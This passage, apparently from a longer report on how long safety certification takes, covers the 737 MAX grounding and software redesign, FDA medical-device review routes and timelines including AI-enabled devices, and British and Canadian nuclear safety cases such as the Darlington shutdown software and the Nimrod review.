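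The committee also describes pressure to stay on schedule. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its avionics regression testing, which checks that changes haven't broken anything that used to work. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents said they felt undue pressure.

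Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and they are plainly angry at both Boeing and the FAA. A February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation OIG is more restrained but supports much of the criticism. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the ODA system did not ensure that delegated staff were independent enough. Nobody has published how much time the delegation saved.

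### From grounding to clearance

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told Boeing to deal with the flight-control software. The agency's final summary, FAA (2020), reports that its review took more than 22 months. That is about two months longer than the grounding, so the review must have begun around January 2019, before the second crash.

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, and many people expected a simple software fix and a quick return to service. Boeing's changes to MCAS itself were fairly modest. The new version compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and it stops before it can overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. An independent board of experts was already reviewing proposed changes to MCAS in spring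 2019.

The rest of the schedule comes mostly from the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), and the faults found in early 2020 come from the House committee's report.

| Step | Date | Months since grounding |
|---|---|---|
| First failure tests of the redesigned software completed | November 2019 | 8 |
| Tests of pilots' workload | week of 2 December 2019 | 9 |
| Flight-control computers fail to start properly on a test aircraft | January 2020 | 10 |
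| Boeing announces fixes for two more software faults | April 2020 | 13 |
| First audit of the software's development | week of 15 June 2020 | 15 |
| FAA certification flights | week of 29 June 2020 | 16 |
| Final failure tests completed | 13 August 2020 | 17 |
| Final software audit completed | 14 September 2020 | 18 |
| International review of pilot training completed | 22 September 2020 | 18 |
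| Boeing submits its final design documents | 16 October 2020 | 19 |
| FAA approves the design, then lifts the grounding | 17 and 18 November 2020 | 20 |

The redesign went well beyond MCAS. Boeing prepared a single safety analysis of the whole system that moves the stabiliser. In reviewing it, Boeing and the FAA found an extremely unlikely fault in a flight-control computer that could have moved the stabiliser without MCAS, leaving the crew's safety dependent on how fast the pilots reacted. Boeing therefore changed the software so that each of the aircraft's two flight-control computers calculates what the stabiliser command should be and compares the result with the other's output. If the commands disagree for a total of one second, each computer blocks the other's commands.

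This led to new faults. In January 2020, the software that monitors start-up stopped the computers from powering up properly on a test aircraft, although it had worked in simulators. During another flight test, a warning light came on because the two computers were using slightly different input data. The April fixes dealt with two faults that did not involve the original MCAS problem. One could have moved the stabiliser, and the other could have disconnected the autopilot during the final approach.

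The FAA also examined the rest of the stabiliser's controls, and this revealed 12 places where wires ran too close together to meet a 2007 safety rule. Boeing asked to leave the wires as they were, but the FAA refused. According to the Business Standard's *Events in Boeing's 737 MAX crisis*, Boeing's plan to separate them dates from 11 March 2020.

The FAA audited the software's development records against DO-178B, the older edition of the standard, to check that Boeing had turned the safety requirements into code correctly. The certification flights took about a week, and the results were satisfactory in every condition flown. Training took longer to settle. Boeing proposed eight new or revised procedures for pilots, and airline crews and regulators from four jurisdictions tried out the training. The FAA then invited public comments, which closed on 2 November 2020.

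This time the FAA handled all MCAS-related approvals itself, but the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails.

The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, or about 33 person-years, not counting work by Boeing or foreign authorities. The whole seL4 kernel, including its proof and tools, took about 23 person-years. The FAA also reports that more than 40 people worked on the review full-time. Forty people working for all 22 months would have spent about twice as many hours, so many of them presumably worked on it for only part of that time.

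### What took up the 20 months

No official account divides the 20 months by cause, but the dates allow an estimate. Testing or auditing of the software continued until 14 September 2020, 18 months after the grounding. The last two months were spent finishing the training review, collecting comments and checking the final documents. The FAA was able to approve the design 32 days after Boeing submitted those documents because it had been reviewing the work all along.

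The MCAS fix itself may have taken less than 18 months, because much of the software work came from the wider safety review, which led to the redesign of the two computers, and then from faults in that redesign. The wiring and training work mostly ran in parallel with the software work and probably added little to the total time. The pandemic may have added some delay, since it arrived halfway through the testing.

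Under the categories the FAA applies to a whole aircraft, the change was neither "substantial" nor "significant", but it still took about a third as long as the original approval of the entire aircraft. Faster coding and automated testing could have shortened parts of this. They would have helped less with problems like the January start-up failure, which appeared in a real aircraft but not in the simulators.

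Institutional reform accounts for little of the 20-month grounding, mainly because most of it happened later. An international panel sent the FAA its recommendations on the MAX's original certification by October 2019, and the agency addressed those that applied to the aircraft before clearing it. The inspector general's audit, which made 14 recommendations on how the FAA certifies aircraft and oversees Boeing, appeared three months after the MAX was cleared. Fierce Sensors reported that the FAA planned to complete the last of these recommendations by the end of 2025.

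In June 2026, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General still listed two recommendations as open. One is to improve procedures and records in the group that reviews pilot training. The other is to update the FAA's Changed Product Rule, which determines how far a new version of an old aircraft must meet current standards. A stricter rule would probably make approvals of models like the MAX take longer.

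After the grounding, FAA inspectors checked every new MAX and issued the certificate it needed before delivery. In September 2025, the agency allowed Boeing to issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks. This can speed up deliveries but doesn't shorten the approval of a new design.

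## Medical devices at the US Food and Drug Administration

Medical devices offer thousands of cases from which to judge how long certification usually takes, while the 737 MAX is only one. Makers need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell products as different as pacemakers, blood tests and software that reads brain scans, and the agency publishes how long its decisions take. It authorised 5,640 marketing submissions in 2025 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *U.S. FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report on Medical Device Regulatory Activities*).

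### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers can sell most of the lowest-risk devices, such as bandages, without any review. Other devices reach the market by one of three main routes.

The most common type of FDA premarket review for medical devices is 510(k) clearance. The maker compares its device with one or more predicates, which are devices already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and test data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests and software documentation, and most 510(k) submissions contain no clinical trial.

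De Novo classification is for new kinds of device that have low or moderate risk but no predicate. The maker has to show, often with clinical data, that the FDA's general rules, alone or with special requirements for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA grants the request, competitors can use the device as a predicate, so they can avoid some of the work the first company had to do.

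Premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves. The manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with evidence that includes a clinical trial. Comparison with an older product is not enough. The FDA may also inspect the factory and consult a panel of outside experts.

Fitzgerald counts 3,238 clearances, 27 De Novo grants and 41 original premarket approvals in 2025. About 98 per cent of these devices reached the market by comparison with an earlier device.

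The choice of predicate may affect how quickly the FDA clears a device. *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of 239 venture-backed companies. Those that compared their first product with a focused set of established devices tended to get clearance sooner. For second products, using the company's own earlier device as the predicate helped. The study covered only cleared applications, so it can't show whether these choices also raise the chance of clearance. Companies with simpler products may also find it easier to pick a focused set of predicates.

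### Two clocks

The FDA measures its review speed in "FDA days", which count only the days when a submission is under review. If reviewers find a serious gap, they send the applicant a list of questions, and the count stops until the answers arrive. A 510(k) applicant has up to 180 days to reply. Total days include both the FDA days and the time the applicant takes to reply.

Suppose the FDA sends its questions on day 55, the maker takes 70 days to answer, and the FDA clears the device 33 days later. The FDA has used 88 days and met its 90-day goal, but the maker has waited 158 days.

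The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) reports that decisions on 510(k)s received in fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024) took an average of 144 days, 75 with the FDA and 69 with the makers. A fifth of the decisions came within 58 days, another fifth took more than 243, and the slowest took 525.

The FDA clock also excludes time spent correcting a submission rejected as incomplete, because it starts when the agency receives a version complete enough to accept. About one 510(k) in five failed this initial completeness check in fiscal 2023, compared with about one in 20 in fiscal 2024.

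### Goals and results

Device makers pay fees to the FDA, which promises in return to meet certain review times. The agency and the industry renegotiate the agreement every five years. The table covers submissions from fiscal 2024, the latest year with almost no cases still open, and counts decisions up to 30 June 2026.

| Route | Goal | Share that met the goal | FDA days | Maker's days | Total days |
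|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 95% within 90 FDA days | 98.8% | 75 | 69 | 144 |
| De Novo | 70% within 150 FDA days | 98.6% | 121 | 126 | 248 |
| PMA, no expert panel | 90% within 180 FDA days | 96.9% | 171 | 149 | 320 |

Submissions that go to an expert panel take longer but are rare. Only two from fiscal 2024 had received a decision by the end of June 2026, after an average of about 500 days.

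Not every decision is favourable. The FDA found that 95 per cent of the 510(k) devices it ruled on were equivalent to their predicates, but it granted only 29 of the 72 De Novo requests. It declined 18, and the other 25 ended because the maker withdrew or stopped responding.

The FDA easily meets the goals for its own review time but does worse on total time, for which it shares responsibility with the industry. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, total time for 510(k)s averaged 127 days in fiscal 2023, against a goal of 128, and 139 days in fiscal 2024, against a goal of 124. For premarket approvals, the fiscal 2023 result was 302 days, against a goal of 290.

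The official result for 510(k)s in fiscal 2023 was 14 days lower than the plain average of 144 days because the fee agreement prescribes its own method of calculation and the two reports cover slightly different submissions. The goal for fiscal 2025 fell to 112 days, while the plain average so far is 141. Even if the official result is again about 14 days lower than the average, the agency and the industry would miss the goal.

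Average decision times for recent years can look too short, because quick cases finish first and the average rises as slower ones close. The average for 510(k)s received in fiscal 2026 is 87 days, but the FDA had decided only about 1,000 of them, and 1,450 were still open. In the FDA's figures, the average for premarket approvals from fiscal 2025 was 229 days at the end of 2025, when half the cases had been decided. Six months later it was 240 days, with 13 of the 86 cases still open. The same survivorship bias affects records of kernel proofs.

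The investment bank BTIG avoids part of this problem because it groups devices by decision date. According to MedTech Dive (2026), BTIG found that the average 510(k) clearance in the first half of 2026 took about 156 days, seven or eight more than a year earlier. For original premarket approvals, the average rose from about 402 days to 599. There were only 23 of these approvals, and a few very slow ones account for much of the increase.

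The FDA cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025 and is now trying to hire more than 2,000 people. The cuts may have slowed some reviews, but the average FDA days for 510(k)s show little sign of it, staying within a day of 75 from fiscal 2023 through 2025. Elsa, a generative AI tool the agency uses for routine tasks, hasn't visibly reduced the average either.

One reason may be that reviewers work to the deadline. At least 40 per cent of the premarket approval decisions for fiscal 2024 submissions came between FDA days 178 and 180. If reviewers do work to the deadline, faster tools may give them more time to look at each file without bringing the decision forward.

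De Novo requests have a longer record, which shows that review times can fall a great deal and then rise again. The average total time fell from 651 days for requests received in 2009 to 186 for those from 2013. It rose to 369 for requests from 2021, during the pandemic, and fell to 240 for those from 2024.

The next fee agreement, for fiscal 2028 to 2032, is unlikely to make reviews much faster. FDA officials say it focuses on making reviews more consistent rather than shorter, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*. The draft keeps the 90-day goal for 510(k)s. Their total-time goal would start again at 128 days and fall to 112 only in 2032, according to the consultancy Innolitics's *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*. The total-time goal for premarket approvals would stay at 285 days.

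### The years before submission

These figures all exclude the time spent designing the device, testing it or running a clinical trial. *The FDA approval process for medical devices* (Fargen et al., 2013) puts the whole path from concept to market at three to seven years.

*FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010) surveyed more than 200 device companies. They reported averages of 31 months for 510(k) devices and 54 months for PMA devices from first contact with the FDA to permission to sell. At today's review times, formal review would make up roughly a sixth of the 510(k) period and a fifth of the PMA period. The survey is old, industry groups supported it, and most of the invited companies did not respond. Companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the true averages could well be lower.

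Makers also spend some of the time before submission waiting for the FDA. They can ask the agency in advance which tests it will want, and it aims to answer in writing within 70 days. It received 4,502 of these requests in fiscal 2025, compared with 4,151 510(k)s. The answers may save time later by preventing a badly designed trial, but the review clocks don't include the wait.

Clinical trials limit how much anyone can shorten the path to approval. A trial that tests whether patients with a new heart valve survive for a year has to follow the last patient enrolled for a year. Better software could help a company design the trial, find patients and analyse the results, but it couldn't shorten the follow-up.

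### Changing an approved device

Most of the FDA's premarket approvals are for changes to devices it has already approved. In 2025 it approved 41 original premarket approval applications (PMAs) and 2,210 supplements, which are requests to change an already approved device, or about 54 supplements for each original PMA. The FDA's report to Congress describes three kinds of supplement that have their own review goals.

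| Change to a PMA device | Type of supplement | Goal for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Significant design change or new use that needs substantial clinical data | Panel-track | 180 FDA days, or 320 with an expert panel |
| Other significant change, for example to software, materials or labelling | 180-day | 180 FDA days |
| Minor change, for example to software, which the FDA and the maker review together | Real-time | 90 FDA days |

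In fiscal 2025 the FDA received 215 requests of the 180-day type and 276 of the real-time type. Panel-track supplements are even rarer. Most of the 2,210 approvals must therefore have been of other kinds, probably largely manufacturing changes, which often need only a 30-day notice. So the devices themselves change less often than the ratio of 54 to one suggests.

When a maker changes a 510(k) device, it either files a new 510(k) or records why it didn't, as these devices have no supplements. It must file if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. FDA guidance from 2017 applies this to software. An update that only strengthens security, or only restores the device to its cleared specification, generally needs no new 510(k). An update does need one if it creates a new risk of serious harm that existing safeguards don't control,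 or if it could significantly affect the device's clinical performance.

The maker of a pump that delivers drugs into a vein can close a security hole or fix a display bug without asking the FDA first, but a new method of calculating the dose would almost certainly need a new 510(k). The maker itself decides whether a change needs a new 510(k), much as Boeing judged how serious a failure of MCAS would be. The FDA may learn of a mistake only from an inspection or an accident.

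These rules fit AI poorly. Retraining a model on new data is meant to change its performance, so even a routine update could need a new 510(k). A company that retrained every three months would have its next version ready before the FDA had cleared the previous one.

### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes to a device when it approves the device itself. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes described in it without a new 510(k) or PMA supplement, as long as it follows the plan. Something similar might work for updates to frontier models.

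Under FDA guidance, a maker's plan for changing an AI-enabled device should have three parts. The first is a list of the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second is a protocol for carrying them out, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of how the changes might affect one another.

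A plan for software that looks for bleeding on brain scans might allow its maker to retrain the model on scans from more hospitals. The maker would test each new version on a fixed set of scans kept out of training. It could release the new version only if it missed no more bleeds and raised no more false alarms than the previous one, both overall and for each make of scanner. The plan wouldn't cover finding strokes as well as bleeds, because that would be a new use.

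The plan therefore moves part of the review to the start. The FDA has to judge the tests before anyone knows the results, and the maker has to predict what it will want to change. A significant change to the plan generally needs another submission. The law also limits gradual drift by requiring a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not later versions made under the plan.

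The FDA had authorised a plan for future changes even before the law changed, when it granted a De Novo request in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that uses AI to help medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. By the end of 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority have such a plan. The plans typically cover changes such as retraining on new data or supporting new equipment.

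Public records show that a device has a plan, but rarely whether its maker has used it. Makers of 510(k) devices generally record updates made under a plan in their own files and don't report each one. This makes it hard to tell how much time the plans have saved, or whether the updated versions perform as well as their makers expected.

AI-enabled devices don't seem to get through the ordinary process any faster than others. Most are for radiology, and most use the 510(k) route. The FDA doesn't publish a separate average for them, but the office that reviews radiology devices took an average of 142 total days for fiscal 2024 submissions, almost the same as the agency as a whole. The office's average for fiscal 2025 is already 150 days.

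More complex models may be harder to review. The FDA's 2026 minutes from negotiations over the next fee agreement list the agency's resources for evaluating complex AI devices among the new topics that outside groups had raised. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal 2027.

### What faster access costs

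Clearance by equivalence is quick because the maker doesn't have to prove from scratch that its device is safe. Critics object that the predicate may never have been proved safe. When Congress set up the system in 1976, devices already on sale could stay on the market and serve as predicates. A new device could then be equivalent to an older one, which was equivalent to an even older one, and so on back to a product that nobody had reviewed.

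The best-known example is DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip implant. The FDA cleared it in 2005 without a clinical trial. Five years later DePuy recalled it worldwide because too many patients needed another operation, and by then surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced its predicates back more than 50 years. Some of the older designs had also done badly in patients.

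Problems seem to pass from predicates to the devices that rely on them. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied the most serious class of recalls, which the FDA uses when a fault could cause serious injury or death. Devices whose predicates had had such a recall were about six times as likely to have one themselves. Part of this may reflect the type of device, since a faulty ventilator is more dangerous than a faulty thermometer, whatever its predicate.

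In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, concluded that the 510(k) process could not reliably establish that a device is safe and effective. It recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it.

Recall counts are weaker evidence against the 510(k) route than critics sometimes suggest, because far more devices come through it than through PMA. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, found that 71 per cent of 113 serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved 510(k) devices and 19 per cent involved PMA devices, a ratio of about four to one. In 2025 there were 79 510(k) clearances for every original PMA. At that rate, the recall ratio would mean that the average PMA device is more likely to be recalled than the average 510(k) device.

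Dubin and colleagues (2021) found that makers had recalled about 11 per cent of the 510(k) devices and 27 per cent of the PMA devices authorised between 2008 and 2017. PMA devices are riskier to begin with, and a fault in a pacemaker is more likely to lead to a recall than the same fault in a hearing aid, so the higher rate doesn't mean that stricter review makes devices worse. These rates also don't show how many 510(k) recalls a clinical trial would have prevented.

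Time pressure on reviewers is a separate risk, and the best evidence on it comes from drug approvals. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data. Device reviewers also make many of their decisions in the last few days before a deadline, so the study would be worth repeating for devices.

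Defenders of faster review point out that patients can die waiting for a device to be approved. The Sapien heart valve, which doctors insert through a blood vessel, went on sale in Europe in 2007 and got FDA approval in November 2011. In the American trial, which enrolled patients too ill for open surgery, about 51 per cent of those on standard treatment died within a year, compared with 31 per cent of those who received the valve. For every 100 such patients who went without the valve during those four years, probably about 20 more died within a year than would have with it. But doctors know how much the valve helps largely because the FDA required the trial.

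Grennan and Town (*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, 2020) tried to weigh the two effects for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. European regulators let stents onto the market earlier and with less testing. Grennan and Town estimated that the American testing requirements were close to the level that gave the greatest overall benefit, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. They also found that closer monitoring after devices go on sale could bring further gains. These results apply to one high-risk device with good data, and the right amount of testing for a low-risk device such as a thermometer is surely lower.

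*Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Robles, 2026) aims to improve the trade-off by combining machine learning with human judgement in 510(k) decisions, so that reviewers can spend more time on the devices most likely to cause trouble. The FDA can also save time by letting accredited outside organisations review some devices first. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in *Medical Devices* that the FDA strengthen its policies for auditing these organisations. At a public meeting in August, industry leaders broadly supported the draft of the next fee agreement, while patient groups wanted more emphasis on the safety of devices already on sale, according to MedTech Dive.

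## Nuclear safety cases in Britain and Canada

British nuclear operators have to argue, starting from the hazards, that their own plant is safe enough, whereas most medical devices reach the American market by comparison with an earlier device. Inspectors then test the operator's argument in detail. The regulators publish the start and end dates of each review of a new reactor design, which show how long a demanding safety case can take.

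### Claims, arguments and evidence

ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) describes a nuclear safety case as a "logical and hierarchical set of documents". Claims about the plant are at the top, and arguments connect them to the evidence below.

A designer might claim, for example, that a reactor will shut down if it loses coolant. The argument could be that the reactor has two shutdown systems, that either is enough, and that no single fault can disable both. The evidence would include test results, calculations and an analysis of everything the two systems share. If an inspector finds that both depend on the same power supply, the argument fails, even if every test result is correct.

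The designer must also show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. In British law, this means making every improvement whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit, so meeting a numerical limit is not enough. ONR says that documents written for foreign regulators are most likely to need extra work on this point and on security.

ONR typically divides a full review into 22 topics, such as control systems, human factors and fire safety, and its specialists examine a sample of the safety case in each. When they find a gap, they send the designer a query, an observation or, for the most serious problems, an issue.

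Rolls-Royce SMR (2026), which is designing a small modular reactor (SMR), has published its plan for answering one observation from the Environment Agency, which reviews the environmental part of the case. The agency found that the link between claims and evidence was unclear in places and that some statements lacked support. The company had also presented some arguments as complete while the work was still going on.

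The company issued a first revised report in December 2025 and planned to merge four reports into one by the end of March 2026. An independent reviewer would then trace the claims to their evidence, and the final version was due in December 2026. Answering this one observation was expected to take about a year. Rolls-Royce SMR's plan also mentions a query numbered 2,429, which gives some idea of how many questions a full review involves.

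### Generic Design Assessment

Since 2007, British regulators have reviewed new reactor designs before anyone applies to build them at a particular site. This Generic Design Assessment (GDA) is voluntary and has up to three steps. In the first, the regulators and the designer agree what the review will cover and identify obvious gaps. In the second, the regulators look for fundamental problems that could rule the design out. In the third, they assess the design in detail. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the steps to take about 12, 12 and 24 months.

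The dates below come mainly from ONR's *Assessment of reactors* and the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations*.

| Design | Began | Ended | Time taken or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | 2007 | December 2012 | over 5 years |
| AP1000 | 2007 | March 2017 | over 9 years, including a pause |
| ACR-1000 | 2007 | 2008 | withdrawn |
| ESBWR | 2007 | 2008 | withdrawn |
| UK ABWR | 2013 or January 2014 | December 2017 | about 4 years |
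| UK HPR1000 | January 2017 | February 2022 | 61 months |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | April 2022 | | 56 months by December 2026, in Step 3 |
| Holtec SMR-300 | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months, Steps 1 and 2 only |
| BWRX-300 | January 2024 | December 2025 | 23 months, Steps 1 and 2 only |
| Natrium | June 2026 | | in Step 1 when last reported |

The first start date for the UK ABWR is ONR's and the second is the Environment Agency's. Two more designs are awaiting assessment. Ministers ordered an assessment of the Xe-100 in September 2026, but the regulators first had to agree timescales and resources, as World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reports. Westinghouse had not confirmed a start date for its AP300 by July 2026, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026).

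The two-step reviews look quick because they leave out the longest step. They end with a statement of the regulators' findings so far, not with acceptance of the design.

### Why the reviews take so long

ONR believes the largest risk to completing an assessment is late or inadequate documents from the designer. A gap in one topic can delay all the others, because the next step begins only when every topic is ready. If the designer asks for a delay, ONR may move its specialists to other work, which can delay the review further.

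The AP1000 took longest partly because Westinghouse, its designer, paused the work until it had a British customer. The pause followed ONR's interim acceptance of the design in December 2011, which left 51 issues to resolve. Closing them took ONR almost three years of regulatory work, so the pause probably accounted for more than two of the five years between interim and final acceptance.

The UK EPR received interim acceptance at the same time, but its designers carried on and finished a year later. In one of the main disputes, the regulators objected that the computer systems for running the reactor and for protecting it were not independent enough of each other, and the designers added a backup system that did not use computers.

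Rolls-Royce SMR's assessment is running late too. World Nuclear News' *Rolls-Royce SMR progresses to final step of UK assessment* gave a schedule of 53 months, ending in August 2026. The Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR fundamental assessment full report* allowed up to 57 months, ending in December 2026. But according to Pynn's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026), the agency's public consultation won't open until February 2027, and the company plans to submit the final version of its case in March.

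The regulators accepted the UK ABWR and UK HPR1000 designs 12 to 13 months after the consultation on each opened. The same gap would put acceptance of the Rolls-Royce design in early 2028, about 70 months after its assessment began. This estimate rests on only two cases, and the regulators are trying to work faster, so acceptance could well come sooner.

The design has also kept changing during the review. The consultation will cover an older version than the one the regulators will judge at the end, so Rolls-Royce SMR has to list the differences and explain what they mean for the environment.

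In May 2026, the regulators announced a target of two years for assessments, half the time that ONR's guidance allows. ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026) describes plans to make more use of foreign regulators' reviews and to combine GDA with the advice that designers can get beforehand. Using another regulator's findings should save work, but some of the apparent saving may come from measuring from a later start. X-energy, which designs the Xe-100, was already going through a preliminary review of selected topics before its GDA began. FDA days can likewise leave out part of a device maker's wait.

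ONR has also used an AI-assisted process to shorten its inspection and assessment guides by an average of 36 per cent, according to its annual report. Shorter guides may help designers understand what ONR wants, but designers still have to produce any missing evidence.

### From an accepted design to a working reactor

Acceptance in GDA doesn't permit anyone to build a reactor. An operator still needs a nuclear site licence, environmental permits, planning consent and ONR's permission to start nuclear construction. It must also deal with the "assessment findings", matters that ONR leaves until the operator has chosen a site, bought equipment or begun testing the plant.

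The acceptance is valid for ten years. ONR doesn't normally repeat its assessment for each site, but a design change can require it to reassess the affected parts and any knock-on effects elsewhere. The seL4 team had to do much the same whenever a change to the kernel affected a shared invariant.

Of the four designs accepted so far, only the EPR is under construction in Britain, and its first plant there, Hinkley Point C, is still unfinished 14 years after acceptance. Developers dropped their plans for the other three, mostly for financial or political reasons, so a faster review would probably not have produced a working reactor any sooner. The delay to the Rolls-Royce design may not matter much either. The design is due to be built at Wylfa in Wales, and World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026) gives 2029 as the expected date of the final investment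 decision there.

### Darlington's shutdown software

In Canada, a dispute over software did hold up a finished reactor, at the Darlington nuclear power station east of Toronto. Each of Darlington's four reactors has two independent emergency shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. The station's owner, Ontario Hydro, left the decision to shut down entirely to software in both systems, whereas earlier Canadian stations had relied more on relays and other hardware. The two programs were written in different languages, Fortran and Pascal, to make a shared mistake less likely.

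In the late 1980s, Canada's regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, would not accept the software on the basis of testing and ordinary reviews. The requirements were written in ambiguous prose, and the code was so hard to follow that reviewers couldn't be sure what it did. There was also no agreed standard for judging such software. The board brought in David Parnas, a computer scientist who had helped develop a way of using tables to specify software for a US Navy aircraft.

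As a simplified example of how the tables work, suppose a system must demand a shutdown when pressure reaches 10 units and cancel the demand when pressure falls to 9. In between, it should leave the signal unchanged so that small fluctuations don't switch it on and off.

| Pressure | Shutdown signal |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | on |
| more than 9 but less than 10 | unchanged |
| 9 or less | off |

The rows cover every possible pressure and don't overlap, which a reader can check at a glance. Now suppose that the code is:

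`if (p > 10) trip = 1; else if (p <= 9) trip = 0;`

A table made from this code would have "more than 10" in its first row. At exactly 10, the code leaves the signal unchanged instead of turning it on. Comparing the two tables exposes the mistake, while a test would find it only if it tried exactly 10 with the signal off.

Parnas, Asmis and Madey (1991) describe the procedure in *Assessment of Safety-Critical Software in Nuclear Power Plants*. One group wrote tables from the requirements, and another wrote tables from the code. A third group proved by hand that the two sets matched, or recorded where they didn't, and other reviewers audited the results. The work found discrepancies that earlier testing and reviews had missed.

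Most estimates of the effort are around 30 person-years, spread over about a year. That is more than the roughly 20 person-years the seL4 team spent on its proof and tools. Some of the difference is presumably because people did the comparisons by hand and the code had not been written with proof in mind.

Darlington's first reactor started up in November 1989 and entered commercial service in October 1990. The software dispute probably delayed it by several months. But construction had begun in 1981, and the station was already years late for other reasons, including government decisions to slow the project.

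The board let the station operate but wanted the software replaced, because any later change would have required repeating much of the manual work. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's designer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, wrote a standard for safety-critical software and redesigned both programs during the 1990s. *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods in an Industrial Project* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003) describes the project. This time the engineers wrote the tables before the code and used software tools, including a proof assistant, to help check that the code matched the tables. The rewrite took several times as long as the original verification, but the reactors ran in the meantime.

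### Sizewell B

Britain had a similar problem with Sizewell B, a reactor that started up in January 1995. Its main protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code. ONR's predecessor wanted two separate arguments, one that the developers had worked to a high standard and another that independent specialists had examined the finished software. Analysts used the MALPAS tool to work out mathematically what each part of the code did, and compared the results with the specification. Engineers also planned tens of thousands of simulated emergencies.

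The number of tests depends on the reliability claimed. If a system fails in one emergency out of n on average, the probability that it passes N independent, realistic tests is:

*(1 − 1/n)^N*

Engineers need 4,603 tests without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, and 46,050 to be as confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, *Evaluation of Safety-Critical Software*, 1990). After any change to the program, they have to restart the count unless someone can show that the earlier tests still apply.

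Sizewell B has a second protection system that does not use software, so the safety case did not need to claim near-perfection for the software-based one. Much of the analysis also took place during construction, so it was less likely to delay the plant's start than the work at Darlington, which came near the end of construction.

### The Nimrod review

A safety case can take years to produce and still make an unsound argument. Between 2001 and 2005, the Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably reached a hot-air pipe.

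Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and they treated the case as a formality. BAE Systems handed over its work with more than 40 per cent of the hazards it had identified still open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without checking the work properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger.

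In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes the more general criticism that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather they looked for ways the system could cause harm. A long safety case makes the problem worse, because few people will read all of it and a gap is easier to miss among thousands of pages.

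Defenders reply that Nimrod shows what happens when people prepare and review a case badly. In *Are "Safety Cases" Working?* (2008), Tim Kelly, who helped develop a widely used notation for safety arguments, acknowledged many of the same faults, including cases that make excuses for a poor design and cases that nobody reads once they are finished. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside consultants.

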